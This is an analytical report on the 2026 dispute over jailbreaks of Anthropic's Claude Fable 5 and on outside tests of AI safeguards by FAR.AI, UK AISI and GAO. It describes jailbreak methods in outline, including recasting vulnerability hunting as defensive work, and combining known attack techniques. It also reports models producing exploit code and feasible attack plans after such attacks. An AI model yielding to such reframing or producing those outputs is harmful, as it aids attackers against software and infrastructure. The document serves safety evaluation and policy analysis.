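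Claude Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic said that this switch happened in less than 5% of sessions and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. The company called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

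Anthropic acknowledged at launch that UK AISI had made early progress toward a universal jailbreak, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security firm Exabeam, warned that such results describe a single moment.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cited "thousands of hours in total" instead of 1,000 hours. The two figures are compatible because the larger one includes work by the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams. The statement repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and said that someone probably would eventually, but it left out UK AISI's early progress toward one.

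Anthropic never claimed that Fable 5 would resist every jailbreak. It said it had tried to ensure that any jailbreak would either be narrow or, if universal, take a lot of resources to produce. It also monitored use of the model to catch successful attacks, and kept customers' data for 30 days to help with this.

### The Amazon report

Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon and another security researcher said they had jailbroken Fable 5, CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic disputed the importance of everything it had seen by June 12, saying that the answers people had obtained were either harmless or minor and that none gave an attacker help that only Mythos could provide.

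The most detailed outside account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it cooperated when they presented the task as ordinary defensive work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. This black-box attack needed little time and no automated search.

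On June 12, Anthropic said that the technique had identified a few minor, already known flaws. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's published list of things that Fable 5 should block includes developing exploits, so the classifiers seem to have missed something they were meant to catch, even if the example was a weak one.

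### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him.

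It is unclear why Amazon tested the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials about Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. Officials told Axios they spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and provided no details of the threat.

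The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a license under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a later congressional letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for all users by about 10 p.m.

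The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for systems that people use over the internet. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the suspension froze developers' automated work partway through and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

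### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons on June 13. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government imposed the controls "reluctantly".

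Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He pointed out that Anthropic itself had campaigned for the government to regulate Mythos as one. He said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of it is secondhand.

Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one said that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic first responded to the Amazon report by calling it "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved the release, although a source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that the government did not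 object.

Officials said they did not restrict other companies' models because none had reached the level of Mythos. This explains why the government did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even though, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April. By the officials' reasoning, a small gap in the safeguards around a very dangerous model can matter more than a large gap around a less dangerous one. That principle is sensible, but whether it applied here depends on what the gap let through.

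Officials also had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given about 50 more organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their talks. The controls were therefore probably based on more than a judgment of the safeguards.

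### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. After the shutdown, it tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested, even the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

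Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail at all. People who defend software need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she considered this the most valuable thing AI can do for security. She wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

Dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. According to SC Media, the signers called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also said the safeguards were already so strict that people in the field had joked about them on launch day.

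The number of signers adds little to the technical evidence, because Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. She had read it and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic had chosen her as its reviewer.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about the particular outputs in the report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. The Amazon researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, so their test could not show whether the technique would uncover a flaw that only Mythos could find. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Settling the question would have required testing the technique on much harder targets and publishing the results. The government published no evidence that the technique gave access to anything more dangerous.

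In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was very unlikely to be wrong, partly because a mistake would have badly damaged its credibility. But he warned against assuming that Anthropic would be right next time, since some company will probably one day insist that a dangerous model is fine.

### The demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted that Anthropic build guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many security experts replied that every current AI model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. Anthropic had said much the same when it released the model. On June 12, it added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release a new one.

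The record of earlier defenses supports the experts. Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of those defenses, was one of the three Anthropic employees due to meet the Commerce Department on June 15.

Those talks ended by June 16 with the controls still in place. Two days later, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger, whereas earlier discussion had focused on preventing every jailbreak.

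On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

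In exchange, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests. It still wanted Congress to write the review process into law. Senator Mark Warner also called for a legal framework with clear rules. OpenAI, which needed the government's permission for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, said such a process should not become the long-term default.

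### The safety margin

Anthropic explains the bypass in terms of what it calls a safety margin. It designed the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as well as those that are ambiguous or clearly dangerous.

A simplified example shows how a lower blocking threshold helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and dangerous requests usually score about 0.9. If the company blocks everything above 0.8, a trick that lowers scores by 0.2 will let dangerous requests through, because they now score 0.7. If it blocks everything above 0.4, the same trick fails on those requests. The trick still works on a request that would have scored 0.5, but that request was probably harmless. The drawback is that the lower threshold also blocks every ordinary request that scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

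Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests inside the margin, or sometimes slightly more ambiguous ones. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific kind of harmful behavior, fall between minor and universal ones. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 to be minor.

At first, outsiders had little means of checking this judgment. To a user who sees the model refuse a task and then do it, a minor jailbreak looks the same as a serious one. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block:

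| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized attacks to test a client's security, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
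| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained was low-risk or benign by this list, which supports Anthropic's account. The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to classify that way. Anthropic called the whole episode routine defensive work, but it also tells users that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

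### What "over 99%" measures

To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behavior described in the Amazon report. It said the classifier blocks the specific technique "in over 99% of cases", and that in the remaining cases the model's answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, described the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique.

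The figure therefore covers only one known technique and is not evidence of robustness to other techniques or adaptive attacks. Anthropic also does not define a "case", so the figure does not show how an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts.

The figure also does not measure how much harm the classifier prevents. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had just reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. An attacker who uses the Amazon technique may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block the request. The change makes more sense as protection against attackers who use the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has, but Anthropic maintains that the technique never reached them.

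Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Even a small error rate could affect many people. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests use the Amazon technique, and the classifier catches 99% of these but flags 1% of the harmless ones. For every million requests, it would stop 99 attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests.

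Some increase in false positives was hard to avoid because the technique looks so much like work in the benign category. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's own account supports that prediction, though she was wrong if she also meant that nobody could block the technique. After the model returned, she titled an article "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

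Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Enterprise AI World, quotes Lutnick's own post, in which he said that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" but did not describe how strong the safeguards were.

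CAISI reportedly praised the old safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the decision to suspend the model. If those safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the new classifier may have done more to settle the dispute than to make the model safer.

### Loosening the biology classifier

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic later loosened its restrictions. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model for other purposes while it worked on a more precise classifier. It said the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

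Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced a narrower classifier. With advice from outside experts, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and had retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Users could now ask about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions.

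Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic therefore says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic has a stronger reason for caution here than in the Amazon case, because its own tests found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not get elsewhere.

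The 99% figure measures blocking, and the 85% figure measures the drop in diverted biology requests, which makes the model more convenient to use. If the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests, the new one would divert about 150, but the figure does not show how many of those 150 are harmless or whether any of the other 850 should still be diverted. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate. Determining whether the change made jailbreaks easier would require a new attack success rate.

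### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The June dispute was partly about the word "serious", for which companies and governments had no agreed definition. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in its Mythos program. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

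A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain ($C$) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth ($B$) is how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
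- Ease of weaponization ($W$) is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability ($D$) is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets 0.

The four scores add up to a total that determines the provisional level, with one exception:

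$$\text{level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } C = 0,\\ \text{band}(C+B+W+D) & \text{if } C > 0. \end{cases}$$

Here "band" means looking up the total in a table of ranges. Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the technique has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can fix the problem soon.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two examples of Anthropic's ratings. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces an example of a common database attack, which anyone can find in a tutorial, is CJS-0.

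One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in free logging software that many other programs used. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, $C$ would be above zero, all four scores would count, and the jailbreak would get a serious rating. If the same technique produced the same output today, $C$ would be 0 because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, and the level would be CJS-0 whatever the other three scores were.

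The scale would probably give the same answer about the Amazon report that Anthropic gave in June. If other models can produce everything in the report, then $C = 0$, and the technique's ease of use and quick appearance in the news don't affect the rating. The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks would then be rated only informational. An official could still object that $C$ should reflect what the technique might unlock, not just what the researchers tried. The official could also cite the rule on raising a level, because Moussouris had said that the behavior could not meaningfully be fixed.

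Measuring against existing tools is a reasonable way to estimate how much risk one more model adds. It is less useful for estimating total harm, since a criminal can still use a well-known flaw against a hospital that has not fixed it. The baseline also includes the developer's own products, so if a company sells a weaker model with fewer safeguards, anything that model can do no longer counts as a capability gain when somebody jailbreaks the stronger one. Competing models, including those with downloadable weights, have the same effect, so ratings will tend to fall over time even if a company fixes nothing.

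In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of software flaws. The new system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Involving a wider group is an improvement, because Anthropic was unlikely to persuade its critics with a scale it wrote alone soon after a dispute over its own product.

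### Disputes over later jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak and that expert testers were still trying. It opened a HackerOne program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks and said it would create a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. A shared severity scale does not determine who rates each jailbreak. For the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic proposed to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

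Researchers who report less dramatic findings have no such assurance. Adam Gleave and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, update safeguards when they choose, and never guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release, so he has better access than most researchers. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

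These disagreements are hard for outsiders to judge. A researcher may say that a jailbreak still works, and the company may reply that the jailbreak unlocks only requests inside the safety margin, which the company never promised to block every time. Both claims can be true. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to compare the model's answers with those of other models, but publishing the evidence could help attackers if the jailbreak is serious. In the Amazon case, Anthropic showed the report to one outside expert, and the government lifted the controls without publishing its own analysis.

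## Outside tests of deployed safeguards

The leading AI companies protect their models with several layers of safeguards, and most published evidence about them comes from the companies themselves. In 2025 and 2026, outside groups including FAR.AI, UK AISI and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) also tested these safeguards and found large differences between companies and between kinds of harm.

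### The layers in use

The table gives publicly documented examples of each layer. A company missing from a row may still use that layer.

| Layer | Documented examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | OpenAI trains models to reason about its safety rules before answering. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection. | Published research on deliberative alignment (OpenAI) and adversarial training |
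| Guard classifiers | Anthropic screens for weapons and cyberattack requests. Google's Chrome has a second model that checks an agent's actions. | Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic; CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's design |
| Monitoring for misuse | Anthropic monitors the use of Fable 5. OpenAI does the same for GPT-6 Cyber. | Ordinary security practice |
| Identity and access checks | OpenAI and Anthropic give their strongest cybersecurity models only to approved users. | Ordinary security practice |
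| Bounties | Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, and Google for serious breaches of Chrome's agent. | Ordinary security practice |
| Rapid patching | Anthropic retrains its classifiers on new jailbreaks. OpenAI and Google have fixed problems that FAR.AI reported. | Ordinary security practice, though Anthropic has published a test of fast retraining |

The access checks are strictest for models built to attack software. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that finds exploitable flaws and helps repair them. Only authorized security researchers can use it (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*).

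Much less is public about Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. FAR.AI found that Grok refuses almost all plain requests for help with chemical weapons or explosives, so it has at least some protection. Meta has released the PromptGuard detector and the Meta-SecAlign model for other developers, but these releases do not show what protects Meta's own assistant.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four companies' safeguards by running the same attacks against all of them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and three older models. They sent every request through each company's own service, so the test covered any filters around a model as well as the model itself.

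The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half make the harmful purpose obvious.

Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 known techniques, most of which they adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer designed.

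To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
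|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

An attack counts as successful in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. By that measure, 77% of the expert's attacks succeeded on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert had not tailored them to either model.

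The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 was not clearly safer than its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains.

### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages, which FAR.AI got by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to confirm that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a first universal jailbreak in a given domain. In simplified notation, their formula is

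$$\text{cost} = c\,\big[K_1 + s\,(K_2-K_1)\big]\cdot m\cdot R .$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker screens each candidate with $K_1 = 8$ attempts, and a share $s$ of candidates pass. Those that pass get a fuller test of $K_2 = 103$ attempts in total, enough to be statistically confident that a candidate works on 75% of requests. The attacker expects to go through $m$ candidates before one passes both tests. $R$ is 1 if all successful jailbreaks are different and higher if many are near copies, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different tricks.

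Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and $R=1$. The attacker then makes an average of $8 + 0.1 \times 95 = 17.5$ attempts per candidate, or 875 attempts for 50 candidates, and spends about $44.

This method gave the following estimates:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
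| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the lower cost figures. It puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at "under $300" each. That is true of the simple averages, but by the more careful method, breaking Gemini costs more than $300 in every domain. For cyberattacks with Grok, it gives $24 instead of $206.

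The announcement also misdescribes the $58 attack cost for Grok 4.5. That figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, but FAR.AI says it was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and the expert's attacks did not produce one on Grok 4.5 either.

All of these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They include the price of the queries but not the attacker's labor or the risk that the company notices thousands of suspicious requests and closes the account. FAR.AI acknowledges that the figures are better for comparing models than as actual prices. The models' ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions.

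### What it means that two models "held"

FAR.AI reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran", meaning that none of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak in any domain. An attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would not have counted as one.

It was also a static test. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. UK AISI had already used one in February 2026 to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

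UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, but FAR.AI found none when it tested the model about two months later. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the meantime. The type of test could also explain the difference, because experts who can keep adjusting an attack may succeed where 1,500 prepared attacks fail.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of candidates would work, and FAR.AI calculated the cost of searching for something that rare. The bound applies only to this kind of search, so a different method might be much cheaper. It is also the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is safer than Grok 4.5 in biology.

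The biology results, including the absence of universal jailbreaks, are less certain than the others because the automated graders missed many real successes. Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, but had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The true miss rate for such a jailbreak may be lower, because FAR.AI chose most of the 600 answers to balance apparent successes and failures.

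FAR.AI reports that the graders agreed with people on 89% of the answers, but this figure is slightly inflated. The first comparison found 86% agreement, with 84 disagreements. Reviewers then rechecked only the 84 disagreements and changed 18 of the human labels. Because they didn't recheck any of the agreements, the review could only raise the rate.

The leaderboard also does not count false positives, which matters especially for Fable 5. FAR.AI tested it in the week of July 13, before Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, so the biology result applies to a stricter and less useful version than the one customers had a month later.

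None of this explains the gap between the models. The graders missed successful jailbreaks on Gemini and the older Grok at similar rates, and a grading error could hardly turn hundreds of jailbreaks into zero. FAR.AI also first screened the two strongest models at a medium reasoning setting and the others at a high one. This favored the attackers against the two strongest models, because a high setting generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

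FAR.AI is not a complete outsider, though, because it has worked with OpenAI. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how FAR.AI helped test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards. Later OpenAI models may therefore be better defended against attacks that FAR.AI's researchers already know. That would be a real improvement in security, but OpenAI's models might then do better on a FAR.AI test than on an equally difficult test by someone else.

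### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the leaderboard. Version 1.0 requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date defenses that stop any known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or weapons in the five domains. In FAR.AI's tests, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were robust to these attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were not.

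FAR.AI does not consider a model secure just because it passes the standard, but if a model fails, attackers can break it with common techniques that other companies already know how to stop. This is a more modest use of a static test than in many papers that introduced defenses.

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers for companies that fall short:

- monitors that read the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer
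- probes that read the model's internal activations, as in Constitutional Classifiers++
- separate filters on inputs and outputs that take the whole conversation into account
- training that makes the model put the developer's instructions above the user's
- tests that combine several attack techniques

FAR.AI argues that weak safeguards are now a choice, because the necessary methods are public and other companies already use them. The leaderboard supports this for the attacks it covers. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The results are notable partly because Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had until recently been pessimistic about stopping determined misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

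A fixed standard can become too easy, as happened with the standard attacks on image classifiers. A company could train its filters on these 67 techniques and pass without becoming much safer against other techniques. FAR.AI keeps some details of the successful attacks private and plans to revise the standard as attacks and defenses improve. Before publication, it gave the developers an unredacted version of its results so they could correct errors and strengthen their safeguards.

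### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found at least one in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden answers that were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The best-known result is a comparison of two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model. The later model took an expert more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in effort and expects a novice would take far longer.

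UK AISI does not name the two models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, its researcher Xander Davies mentions work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic, but does not link the times to particular products. Two models are also too few to establish an industry-wide trend, and UK AISI chose biological misuse, one of the best-defended domains.

Other domains were much easier to attack. Davies puts the time at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. UK AISI suggests this is because some filters cover only one kind of harm, and because a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. A seven-hour result for biology therefore doesn't show that a company's model resists requests for help with fraud or hacking.

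The type of access matters just as much. Davies found models with downloadable weights about 15 times easier to break. Users of these models can turn off outside filters and easily remove the trained refusals, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

A model's capability only weakly predicts how well it resists attacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a large public contest on AI agents, which it ran with Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). UK AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defenses, a conclusion that fits FAR.AI's later results.

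Expert hours are easier to understand than an attack success rate, but they depend on the expert's tools. An automated attack may run for days with little human effort, so how strong a safeguard looks could depend on whether the attack is measured in expert hours or total cost. UK AISI's February 2026 attack on the best-defended systems was automated, and a fair comparison with the 2025 figures would need to include its computing costs and number of queries.

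Even seven hours is not long for a determined attacker. UK AISI argues that safeguards are useful because they delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. On this view, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if experts always break it eventually.

### Covert tests by the US government

The GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested chatbots without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible attack plans. Two helped plan a bombing, and the other two an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that this took less than 12 hours with each chatbot.

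The GAO's results don't necessarily contradict the clean results for Claude and OpenAI on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The GAO ran its tests in the spring, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out. It also tried to get one complete plan from each chatbot, while FAR.AI looked for a technique that worked on most requests in a domain. Choosing a place and time for an attack involves ordinary information, which is harder for a filter to recognize as dangerous than instructions for making a nerve agent.

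Readers cannot use the GAO's result to rank the companies, because the GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to only one of the two scenarios and replaced the names with letters in its results. A feasible plan also does not show how much the chatbot added to what a person could have found elsewhere. The tests show that all four companies' safeguards could fail against patient investigators. Bot Mutiny reports that company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

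### Newer models

By late 2026, all four companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard had released newer models. Gray Swan, which developed circuit breakers, tests many of these models with attacks from its public contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 contests and 8.5 million conversations, and gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards.

In November 2026, a single attempt to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success for chemical weapons. On Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 attempts involving chemical weapons would succeed about 25% of the time on the OpenAI model and 69% of the time on Google's. The real figures are probably lower, since attempts are not fully independent. A single success is also much less than a universal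 jailbreak, so these rates do not show whether Google has fixed the weakness that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

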